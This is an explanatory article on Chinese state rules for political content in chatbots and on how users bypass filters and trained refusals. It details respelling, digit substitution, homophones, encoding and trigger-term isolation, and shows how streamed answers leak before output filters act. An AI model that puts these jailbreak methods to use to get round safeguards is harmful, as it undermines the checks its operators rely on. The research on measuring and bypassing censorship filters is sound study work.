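# How well output filters and trained-in refusals hold when users try to bypass political content rules in chatbots

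## State content rules for chatbots and where they can be enforced

Political content rules for chatbots are government requirements that companies keep certain political material out of a chatbot's answers or present it in an officially approved way. China has particularly detailed rules, and most of the evidence on how well such rules hold comes from Chinese services. A company can enforce the rules by training the model, the neural network that writes the answers, to decline or to give the official account. It can also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect what users type and what the model writes. Users who want the restricted material try to bypass both.

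### What China requires of providers

The main Chinese rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. According to AGORA's English text (2023), they cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that other programs call through a programming interface. The measures do not cover companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

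Article 4 obliges providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party-state's official list of civic virtues, and to keep out prohibited content. The political items include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, and harm to the nation's image, listed alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. "Harming the nation's image" has no obvious boundary, so a company has to guess what it covers. Guessing wrong is risky because Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, in effect treating a chatbot's answer as something the company published.

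Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault, and report to the authorities. The required repairs therefore apply to both the delivery of answers and the model itself.

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", such as public chatbots that answer general questions, must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, and submits the report with its filing. If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers with the local internet office instead. The CAC had approved 40 models and applications by early 2024, according to Yu's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. By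 October 31, 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each live app must display the name and number of the filed or registered model behind it. The registered apps rely on models that other companies trained, so they probably share any gaps left by that training.

### The numbers in the security standard

A national standard defines the vague duties of Article 4 in counts and percentages. The first version, a technical document called TC260-003, came out in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).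 The drafters of the 2025 text include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, which are among the companies it applies to.

Both editions list 31 risks. Eight concern violations of socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial wrongs, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers. The main numbers are the same in both editions.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
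|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | none | none |
| Questions that test the safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and it needs an update at least once a week. The 2024 edition uses "should" for the list sizes, so a provider that falls short of them can still receive a clean overall assessment, but it uses "shall" for the refusal rates. The 2025 edition moves the lists, the question banks and the refusal rates into an appendix of reference methods and keeps only the 90% mark in its main text. The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is a recommended one,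 but it exists to support filing and registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to meet it.

A model can pass even if it answers up to 15 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and includes prohibited content in up to 100 of its answers to 1,000 sampled content questions.

The rules also limit refusals. The bank of questions that a model should not refuse has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. It has to give acceptable answers, which is presumably one reason companies train official-sounding replies into their models as well as refusals.

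The 90% mark applies to "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing, so a company cannot meet it by putting a strict filter behind a model that fails the test. The refusal marks also refer to the model, though the text does not repeat the definition there. A separate clause requires providers to use keywords, classification models or other means to detect forbidden material in what users type. For models that run on a user's own phone or computer, the 2025 edition adds a check on the generated text with tools such as keyword lists. Providers must also screen the training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

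Neither edition requires disguised requests in the tests, so a pass is decent evidence of how a chatbot handles plain questions but very little evidence of how it handles disguised ones. The rules for the question banks set their size and subject coverage, and the 2025 edition adds languages and media, but none of the rules concern phrasing. A company could choose to include role-play or coded questions. The 2025 edition also describes a bank for use in training whose questions are "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which could include them. Otherwise, the only requirement concerning deliberate attacks is that providers monitor incoming text for injection and adversarial attacks, and an assessor checks compliance by reading documents and logs. The duty to refuse covers only questions that are "obviously" extreme or "obviously" solicit forbidden material.

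The Chinese rules and plans of 2026 add to this system but, as far as the published texts show, do not change its numbers. New measures for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user took effect on July 15, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). In June, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) ordered 29 compulsory standards, including one on the security of AI agents to be completed within 18 months. GB/T 45654 is not on the list. Enforcement tightened during the year, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to sector-specific rules.

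### One question's path through a hosted service

Most people encounter these rules through a hosted service, a chatbot or programming interface that a company runs on its own servers with its own filters. For example, a user might ask a hosted chatbot with web search, in plain Chinese, what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the company's filters.

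An input filter may check the question before the model answers. A keyword filter is a program outside the model that blocks text containing listed words or combinations of words. A classifier filter is a separate model that classifies a question, an answer or a whole conversation as allowed or forbidden. Keyword filters are fast and inexpensive to run, but they tend to over-block, which means they withhold permitted content because it resembles forbidden content. For example, a tourist who asks about the square's opening hours uses some of the same words as the user in the example. An input filter may also steer the model instead of blocking the question, since TC260-003 requires providers to check what users enter in every conversation so as to "guide the model" towards positive content.

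If the question gets through, the service may search the web for pages to base its answer on. A search filter can remove pages or whole sites from the results before the model receives them. The user sees no refusal, but the model bases its answer on fewer sources or more official ones.

The model then writes its reply. It may give a trained refusal, which is a refusal in its own words that it learned in training. It may instead give a scripted answer, an official-sounding reply learned in training that replaces a real answer. Or it may use deflection, withholding the requested help without openly refusing, for instance by changing the subject or offering generalities.

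The output filter comes last and checks the model's answer, again by keywords or by classifier. It can block a reply before it appears or withdraw one the user has begun to read. In 2024, Yu described a simple version of the whole system, in which a sensitive word in either the user's message or the model's reply forced the user to restart the conversation.

A jailbreak is a reworded or disguised request that gets a model or service to give what it would otherwise withhold. Four classes matter for political content:

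- Encoding changes the form of the text, by respelling words or putting them into a code, so that the listed words no longer appear as such.
- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character or inside a story, so that the request looks less like the ones it learned to refuse.
- Rewording keeps the meaning and changes the expression, through a euphemism, say, or an academic framing.
- A gradual conversation spreads the request over several turns, none of which looks objectionable alone.

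Each class of bypass works better against some layers than others. Encoding a question can get it past a keyword filter, but the model still has to recover the meaning, and if it replies in ordinary words, the output filter can match them. Role-play targets the model's trained-in refusals but isn't designed to avoid a list of forbidden terms. Rewording avoids the listed terms, but a classifier based on meaning may still catch it. Building up to a request gradually over a conversation exploits any layer that examines one message at a time.

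Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a jailbreak obtains the withheld content. This rate can overstate how well the jailbreak works, because some services would have answered some of the questions without it. The conditional attack success rate counts only requests that the service refused when asked plainly. For example, if a service answers 20 of 100 political questions when asked plainly, and a jailbreak gets it to answer those 20 plus 40 of the 80 it refused, the attack success rate is 60%, but the conditional rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The gap is wider for services that answer more of the plain questions.

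### Telling the layers apart from outside

Companies rarely publish how their filters work, so outsiders have to infer from the form of a reply which layer acted. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) offer the clearest scheme for doing this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to a request for information about a named political figure, covering 2,371 people and the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3% were refusals, which they sorted into three kinds.

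An error refusal occurs when the service returns a moderation error instead of an answer. A canned refusal is a preset message. Noels and colleagues took a message to be prewritten if exactly the same text came back for enough different people. A generated refusal is any other response that a second language model judged to be a refusal. The researchers assume that error and canned refusals come from a filter, triggered by either the question or the answer, and that generated refusals come from the model's training.

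A moderation error is good evidence of a filter, since it has to come from software around the model. Canned text is weaker evidence, because a heavily trained model can repeat one stock sentence word for word, and a filter could in principle vary its wording. When asked about the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, DeepSeek's chatbot returned an apology and a description of itself as an assistant "created by DeepSeek to be helpful and harmless". Based on the wording alone, either the model or a filter could have produced that reply. Some generated refusals are also not political censorship. Noels and colleagues found that the model had sometimes declined because it lacked information about who the person was.

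The scheme also misses scripted answers, because they are not refusals. The same researchers tried to catch some of what it misses by looking for omissions, which they defined as points that at least 80% of the models mentioned and one model left out. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them. The evidence is thin, because the main analysis covered accusations of crimes in English-language answers, and the models reached 80% agreement for only 9 of 57 figures born in China.

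Another approach compares a company's model with and without its filters. Yu asked Chinese models political questions on Hugging Face, a public platform for downloadable models, and again on the companies' own Chinese sites. DeepSeek's answers followed the official line in both places, which points to training. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qianwen defended mocking leaders as free expression, but on the Chinese site it hedged. A filter that only blocks answers cannot write a hedged one, so the difference suggests another model version or hidden instructions. However, Qianwen also sometimes changed its answer when Yu repeated a question.

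Chatbots from outside China also refuse political questions. In the tests by Noels and colleagues, the two Russian models, YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often about people born in Russia. YandexGPT gave both canned and generated refusals, so it probably combined filters with training, as the Chinese services do. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it once replied only that many websites cover the topic and gave a link to Yandex's search engine. The pattern fits moderation aimed at a domestic audience, but it doesn't establish whether the state demanded that moderation or the companies were being careful. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, also returned many errors, and it refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries.

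### Three standards of robustness

Whether content rules are robust depends on whom they are supposed to stop. The regulator's test is the least demanding standard. To pass, a service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, and at least 90% of the model's raw answers must be free of forbidden content. The provider may write the questions and run the test itself, and it doesn't have to include disguised questions.

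Ordinary users ask in plain words, perhaps rephrase once, and then give up or accept the answer they get. They don't study filters, which makes them easier to stop in some ways. But they also use slang, make typing mistakes, and ask about things that no question bank anticipated, so a service can do well on its prepared questions and still accidentally give these users answers it was meant to block. The relevant measures are how often plain and lightly reworded questions get a real answer, and how often users mistake a scripted answer for a real one.

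Determined users know or suspect that a chatbot has several layers of protection. They try one disguise after another, learn from each failure and need only one success, so the success rate of a single attempt understates their chance of getting through. If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of working and is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks a phrase once will normally block it again, and the Chinese standard provides for suspending users who keep entering forbidden material. Both facts lower the figure for someone who merely repeats a question. They lower it less for a user who changes the disguise each time, and not at all for one who downloads the model and runs it without the company's filters.

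## Filters on the question, the search results and the answer

The data that a service sends to the user's browser is much better evidence of which layer produced a refusal than the refusal's wording, because the data can include error codes, search results and pieces of an answer that don't stay on the screen. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded this data for five Chinese chatbots and worked out the stage at which each one stopped a conversation.

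### How the researchers located the filters

The team, from the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that were likely to set off a filter. Each question had versions in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, the researchers ran the full set five times on each of five services with web search switched on, for 1,200 chats per service: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

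A program opened a new chat for each question, typed it one character at a time as a person would, and saved whatever the browser displayed. The researchers also decrypted and recorded the traffic between their own browser and the company's server. They compared the two records to find where each block had happened. They counted an input block if the server stopped the chat before any search or answer, a block after the search if search results arrived but no answer followed, and an output block if part of an answer had already arrived.

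The counts exclude refusals that the model itself wrote, which end like any other answer and carry no filter error. A service with few filter blocks may therefore still decline questions or give the official account because of its training.

The team also chose the questions to provoke the filters, so the blocking rates are weak evidence of how often the filters block political questions in general. They asked each question in a new chat, so the study does not cover filters that check a whole conversation. Ablove and colleagues ran their measurements from the United States. In February 2025 they had also tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the filters worked the same way. None of these places is in mainland China, where a company could run stricter filters.

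### From the question to the deleted answer

Qwen's handling of the English question "Who is the leader of China?" shows how the stages fit together. The browser sends the question to Alibaba's server, where the input filter checks it. This question passed, but if it had failed, the server would have rejected the request with an error naming the input stage, without searching or answering. Qwen then decides whether to search the web, which it did in 98% of the chats that passed its input filter.

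The model then wrote a correct and uncritical answer, which named Xi Jinping as the leader of China and said that he is president and draws influence from his position in the Communist Party. The server sent this text to the browser a few words at a time, then sent an error showing that the output had failed an inspection. The browser replaced the answer with a notice about a connection problem and a warning that "output text data may contain inappropriate content".

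Nothing in that answer looks like subversion, separatism or harm to the nation's image, so this was over-blocking. The simplest explanation is that the filter matched Xi's name. In every language, DeepSeek also let the question through and then blocked the answer in at least four of the five runs. Kimi's input filter blocked the question in simplified Chinese but not in traditional Chinese.

The response a user sees depends on the service and the stage of filtering. When Qwen's input filter blocks a question, the user gets an explicit content warning. Baidu-Chat shows a pop-up that suggests another topic. Doubao shows a similar pop-up with a one-line apology that looks like an ordinary answer. DeepSeek shows only a polite refusal in the chat window, with no warning. Without inspecting the network traffic, a user can't tell whether a filter or the model produced the refusal.

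Chatbots can block a search before or after the results arrive. Baidu-Chat sometimes showed what it was going to search for, then stopped before sending any results. Because Baidu-Chat uses the question itself as the search phrase, this block works much like an input filter. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also stopped some chats after the results had arrived. Kimi's server then sent the browser a command to remove the results, but the links had already reached the user's machine.

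A search filter that drops pages before the model receives them would not show up in the traffic, because those pages never leave the company's servers. Ablove and colleagues looked at the ten domains that each service returned most often, 33 different domains in total, and found that China's national firewall blocks seven of the 33, including Wikipedia's and the *New York Times*'s. But Baidu-Chat returned a Baidu link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform that ByteDance owns. A preference for a company's own pages could be commercial, but it also gives the model more sources that already comply with Chinese rules.

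The chatbots sometimes blocked an answer even when their search had returned foreign sources. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 cases in which its search had returned Wikipedia pages, nearly always at the output stage. Qwen blocked 34 of 373 such cases. DeepSeek's rate may be high because the model repeated what it found and the output filter then caught it. DeepSeek also seldom completed a search, and may have done so mostly for questions that were likely to be blocked anyway.

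Output filters differ most in how they hide the text. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi replace the answer with an error message. Doubao stops partway and ends with its standard apology. Baidu-Chat sends the browser the complete answer but displays only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. In one example from slides by Ablove and colleagues, the screen showed a single sentence saying that Mao's Cultural Revolution had turned China from a traditional, agricultural society into a modern, industrial one. The hidden text described a power struggle that made Mao the country's absolute ruler. A user would have read a more favourable account than the model wrote, with little reason to suspect a filter.

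Some checks end in a warning instead of a block. Baidu-Chat and Qwen occasionally left a full answer on the screen and added a notice that the content might be sensitive. Doubao's traffic included a risk code between 0 and 13, and every blocked chat had the code 1, 5, 6 or 13. The researchers could not tell what the numbers stand for, but they suggest that the software sorts content into several categories and blocks only some of them.

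### How much each service blocked

The table counts a question as blocked if a filter stopped it in at least one of the five runs. The last three columns break down each service's blocks by the stage at which they happened.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share of all 1,200 chats blocked | Input | Search | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 42% | 0.2% | 21.2% | 78.6% |
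| Kimi | 117 | 32% | 15.6% | 31.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 19% | 37.8%, including a few after search | counted under input | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 62 | about 19% | 74% | none | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | under 6% | 88.7% | none | 11.3% |

The same regulator oversees all five companies, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many of the questions as Doubao. Companies have to guess what counts as harmful under the rules, and these five evidently guessed differently or relied on different layers. Doubao's low count does not show that it is the most open of the five, because its model may have avoided the forbidden material without a filter.

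The first two columns of numbers show that DeepSeek blocked 88 questions at least once and Qwen only 62, but both blocked about 19% of their chats. Most of Qwen's blocks came from its input filter, which stopped the same questions every time. Most of DeepSeek's came from its output filter, which stopped more questions but each one less often.

Language affected which questions were blocked more than how many. Qwen blocked 16 of the 80 questions in English, 24 in simplified Chinese and 22 in traditional Chinese, and the other services also blocked slightly fewer in English. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each had an input filter that stopped exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but largely different ones in English. For example, Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, while the Chinese versions usually got full answers. This pattern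 is easier to explain if the company keeps a separate list of words for each language than if the filter judges meaning.

### Why the input filters were consistent and the output filters were not

When the input filter of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five runs. Qwen's filter, for example, blocked 33 questions a total of 165 times. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to June 4. The team saw Baidu-Chat block at the input stage only once, although its blocks just before the search had a similar effect.

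The output filters were much less consistent. Across the five services, Ablove and colleagues found 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, counting a question once for each service that blocked it. The filters blocked only 29 of these, about 8%, in all five runs. DeepSeek's output filter blocked 70 questions a total of 143 times, an average of about two of the five runs per question. Kimi's blocked 82 questions a total of 203 times, an average of about two and a half runs.

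The difference comes from the text each filter checks. An input filter checks the user's question, so a fixed list of words gives the same result whenever someone repeats the question in the same words. An output filter checks the model's answer, which can vary each time because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. One answer to a question about censorship may name a banned website, while the next describes the subject in general terms. The same rule may then block the first answer but not the second.

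This explanation fits the questions whose answers output filters reliably blocked. It is hard to say who leads China without writing "Xi Jinping". Baidu-Chat regularly blocked its answers about tensions between the United States and China, and such answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Still, the study did not test whether a filter treats the same answer the same way twice, so some of the variation could come from the filters.

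Repeating a question unchanged is pointless against a consistent input filter but often works against an output filter. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* reports that DeepSeek displayed a full answer and then replaced it with an error message, but when the testers entered the same prompt in a new chat, the answer stayed. An answer that gets past the filter may still not be frank, since the model may have produced a vaguer or more official one that contained nothing to block.

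In separate tests, the researchers got past the input and output filters for every blocked question by changing or replacing particular words.

### Answers that arrive before the filter acts

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. The company can send each piece to the user immediately, which is called streaming, or hold the text until a filter has checked all of it. Holding it is safer, but the user may have to wait many seconds for any text to appear. All five services streamed, and each sent some or all of the forbidden answer to the user's machine before blocking it.

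When a chatbot streams its answer, the filter has to check unfinished text. If the offending word comes late, the browser has already received everything before it. On average, the interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were nearly as long as their uninterrupted ones. Kimi's filter interrupted answers earlier. Baidu-Chat's answers were complete because the company hid the text only on the screen.

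Ablove and colleagues show the whole sequence for a request to Qwen about mass surveillance in China. The service first retrieved pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*. It then sent several paragraphs based on them, including a passage on how a mobile app was used to help detain Muslims in Xinjiang. The error arrived after these paragraphs, and only a content warning remained on the screen.

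Journalists had noticed the effect two months before the measurements, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download charts. Meyer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the service typed out paragraphs about human rights violations against Uyghurs and then replaced them with a stock message: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same with an account of the Tiananmen massacre. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, the answer disappeared after a few seconds.

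The most widely shared case involved the "Tank Man" photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, describes a screen recording in which a Reddit user identified the picture only by the tanks and the man's grocery bags, without naming the place or the year. When PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) repeated the test, the answer gave the picture's name and date and disappeared just after the word "Tiananmen". When Ars Technica's testers asked directly what happened during the massacre, DeepSeek declined immediately. A filter on the question cannot match a word that appears only in the answer, so the output filter had to catch the Tank Man answer, and it acted too late to keep the text from the user.

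Later in 2025, Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* described a similar cut-off in Chinese. The organisation asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as the model began to write "Liu", presumably for Liu Xiaobo. A comparison of the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also disappeared.

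These are individual trials, nearly all with DeepSeek, so they cannot show how often answers disappear. But their results closely match the traffic measurements, including on the kinds of words that seem to trigger the filter.

A user who is watching the screen sees part of the answer and learns that the company removed it, but one who looks away for a few seconds may see only the refusal. A screen recording preserves the text, and a user with the right technical skills can read it in the browser's traffic, as the researchers did. The companies could check each passage before sending it, which would close this gap without any improvement to their filters but would slow the service. Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last.

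### What later tests have found

The services changed during the study. Alibaba opened Qwen to the general public, after first offering it only through a business console, and Baidu-Chat began hosting DeepSeek's models beside Baidu's own. The companies have also released several generations of models since March 2025. Later tests are either much smaller or cover programming interfaces instead of chat websites, so they cannot show whether blocking rates have risen or fallen, though they do show that both input and output filters are still in use.

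In November 2026, DeepSeek was still deleting text it had already shown to users. Testers for AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) put six questions about feminism in China to nine models in one night, in Spanish and Chinese, and twice saw text appear and then vanish. One question, asked in Spanish, was whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them on the screen. The summary accurately stated that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) lists the promotion of "extreme feminism" among the targets of its internet clean-up campaigns. The CAC announced this publicly. A little later, DeepSeek replaced the summary, the search details and the model's visible reasoning with the stock message from January 2025, almost word for word.

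The companies' programming interfaces have filters too. In February and March 2025, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek's interface returned only the error "Content Exists Risk" for some of 646 sensitive topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded the same error. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reported errors from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 Max on sensitive questions about Taiwan and attributed them to a filter that intercepts the question before the model receives it. That study reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the route can affect whether a request is refused. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, put routine questions about companies' annual reports to Chinese models and found that filters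 refused about 0.08% of them. Refusals depended as much on how the request reached the model as on which model it was.

The most precise recent evidence on input filters comes from an experiment unrelated to politics. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had AI models play a guessing game over as many as 1,024 randomly chosen opening paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. The interface for Moonshot's Kimi K3 rejected most requests containing the full set, and the interface for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rejected all of them. Neither error message identified which passage had triggered the rejection, so Potash found it by repeatedly halving the text and resubmitting each half.

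On Kimi, three paragraphs triggered the filter. They described a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged intellectual Luo Longji, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. On GLM, the search ended with the paragraph about Cheng, so it is unknown whether the other two also trigger that filter. The Cheng paragraph is also a less certain case of political filtering, because it mentions an accusation that he solicited prostitutes, which he denies. GLM accepted the text once Potash removed the sentence containing both the accusation and the detention, so either could have triggered the filter.

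These filters let through more than 99% of the paragraphs, but they blocked text regardless of context. A single encyclopedia paragraph about Taiwan's navy or dissidents could cause the service to reject a request of some 126,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), even though the user was not asking about either subject. The longer the documents that people give a chatbot, the more likely they are to include such a paragraph.

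Kimi's filter was also less predictable than the input filter that Ablove and colleagues tested. It rejected one request ten times in a row after passing the identical request twice, and it let one of eight games with the full set run to the end. Potash does not establish why. The two tests used different products and very different lengths of text, so the filter has not necessarily become less reliable since 2025. But the near-perfect consistency that Ablove and colleagues measured on short questions does not extend to everything a user can submit.

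## Respelling and encoding against keyword filters

A keyword filter searches for exact strings of characters. If "Tiananmen" is on its list, a full stop after each letter, a digit in place of a vowel or a simple misspelling can prevent a match. Respelling works because the language model behind the filter can usually still work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence. Its training text is full of typing errors, slang and codes.

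### Getting past two filters

Chinese gives writers more ways to disguise a keyword than English does. They can replace characters with pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, or with homophones, characters that sound the same. They can also split a character into parts that a Chinese reader can put back together. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) gives the example of 树 ("tree"), which becomes 木又寸. A zero-width character is invisible on screen, so a word containing one looks normal, but the stored text is different and a literal match fails.

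Encoding goes further and rewrites the whole text by a fixed rule. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Base64 turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols that few people can read without a program.

Disguising the question doesn't get the answer past an output filter, so the user also needs the chatbot to answer in altered spelling. Chatbots will often do this because companies train them to follow instructions about how to write.

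Web search can expose a respelled term to filtering. Ablove and colleagues asked Kimi about "Tank Man" with the letters of each word reversed, and the question got past the input filter. Kimi then decoded the name, searched for it in normal spelling and blocked the chat once the results arrived. Users can remove this stage by switching search off.

### DeepSeek on Tiananmen with altered spelling

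The first widely reported cases involved DeepSeek, and in all of them users got the chatbot to change the spelling of its answer. The earliest appears in a December 29, 2024 update to The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024). Users had found that DeepSeek-V3 gave more balanced or more critical answers about China, including a detailed Western account of the 1989 protests, if it put full stops between the letters.

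A month later, when DeepSeek's app became popular abroad, a Reddit user asked about Tank Man and told the chatbot to replace some letters with similar-looking digits. According to the Daily Dot (2025), DeepSeek had previously said the subject was beyond its scope, the stock message that replaces deleted answers. This time it answered, and the Guardian quoted it as calling the photograph "a global symbol of resistance". Another user got an answer in the same style saying the Cultural Revolution had caused immense suffering and millions of deaths.

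*Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen* (Hombert, February 9, 2025) describes the same method with all five vowels replaced. Hombert, a finance professor at HEC Paris, first asked in plain English what had happened in Tiananmen Square and got a polite refusal. With the vowels replaced, DeepSeek's answer described a military crackdown that killed "hundreds or possibly thousands of civilians". DeepSeek then wrote, still in code, that individual freedoms had faced growing restrictions under Xi. When Hombert asked why it refused to discuss Tiananmen, its reply gave avoiding censorship and legal trouble as the reason. Hombert took this as a sign that the chatbot understood the trick, but a model has no access to the filters around it and may have repeated what people commonly write about Chinese censorship.

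These reports come from people who succeeded, so they don't show how often the method failed. Most are consistent with an output filter that checked for normally spelled words. The Decoder's case is harder to explain that way, because when its own testers had asked about Tiananmen in plain words, DeepSeek gave a sanitised history and then changed the subject to China's achievements. That sounds like a scripted answer, which a keyword filter can't write. Asking for odd spelling may therefore have changed what the model would write as well as what the filter could detect, although a differently phrased question could have had the same effect.

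### Homophones and code words on Chinese social media

Hombert compared the method to the Soviet habit of calling the KGB "the crocodile". A closer precedent is the wordplay Chinese internet users have used for years to get around keyword filters on social media. "River crab" (*héxiè*) sounds almost the same as "harmonise" (*héxié*), which is slang for censoring. "Grass mud horse" sounds like an obscene insult, and Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* explains that users turned it into a mythical alpaca-like animal to mock the censors.

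Mandarin is well suited to this because it has few distinct syllables. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, counted 12,166 different characters in a sample of posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Ignoring tones, these characters had only 419 sounds, an average of at least 29 characters per sound. A two-character word could therefore have more than 800 spellings that sound alike. Most of them mean nothing, but a reader who says them aloud may recognise the word.

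The three researchers wrote a program that replaced censored words with homophones, choosing at random from 20 candidates so that a censor could not block them all by adding one new spelling to the list. They took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and reposted each one twice from new accounts, once in the original wording and once with the homophones. Weibo published 576 of the disguised posts and 552 of the originals. After 48 hours the difference was small, with 337 disguised posts and 326 originals still visible. The homophones mainly delayed removal. Among the posts that Weibo removed one by one, the disguised ones lasted 3.9 hours on average and the originals 1.3.

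Three native speakers read each of the 608 disguised posts, and for 605 of them, at least two of the three reported no difficulty understanding the post. But readers could name every original word in only about 30% of the readings, so they often got the gist without decoding everything.

Many of the posts concerned old news and the accounts had no followers, so Weibo may have watched them less closely than usual. It is still plausible that disguising a post gets it past the automatic check and that a slower check, probably by a person, catches it later. A chatbot that answers within seconds leaves no time for a person to review the reply before the user reads it.

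### Every blocked question got through

Ablove and colleagues ran the most thorough test of respelling against chatbot filters. They took every question that a filter on any of the five services had blocked in their March 2025 measurements. Input filters had blocked 41 different questions and output filters 197, and the researchers got all of them through.

To understand the input filters, the team submitted the names and sensitive terms from each question without the rest of the sentence, singly and in combination. Every blocked question contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself. The team then changed letters in the English terms and substituted homophones in the Chinese ones until the question passed. The same approach got past the block that Baidu-Chat applies just before it searches.

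Together, the two findings are strong evidence of keyword matching. A filter that assessed the meaning of the whole question would be less likely to react to two or three terms on their own, and a homophone the model could still interpret should not have got past it so reliably.

Bypassing the output filters took more work because the researchers had to predict which forbidden words would appear in the model's answers. Experts listed the likely ones, and the researchers asked the model to use substitutes. Where that was impossible, they asked for misspellings throughout. But these instructions also contained sensitive words, and 36% of the final questions included at least one term that the input filter also blocked. For example, "Great Firewall", the common name for China's national internet filter, set off Kimi's input filter. The researchers then had to disguise the instruction as well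 as the answer. In one successful chat with Baidu-Chat, they misspelled "Tiananmen Square" in the question, and the model abbreviated the sensitive words in its reply.

The 100% success rate describes what a patient and well-informed user can do, because the researchers kept trying until something worked and had help from specialists in Chinese censorship. A single improvised misspelling is much less likely to work. The result for input filters is more impressive than the result for output filters. The input filters had been so consistent that when a disguised prompt passed, the disguise was clearly the reason. The output filters often fail anyway, so getting past them is a smaller achievement, even though the team designed its output tests with the randomness of the model's answers in mind.

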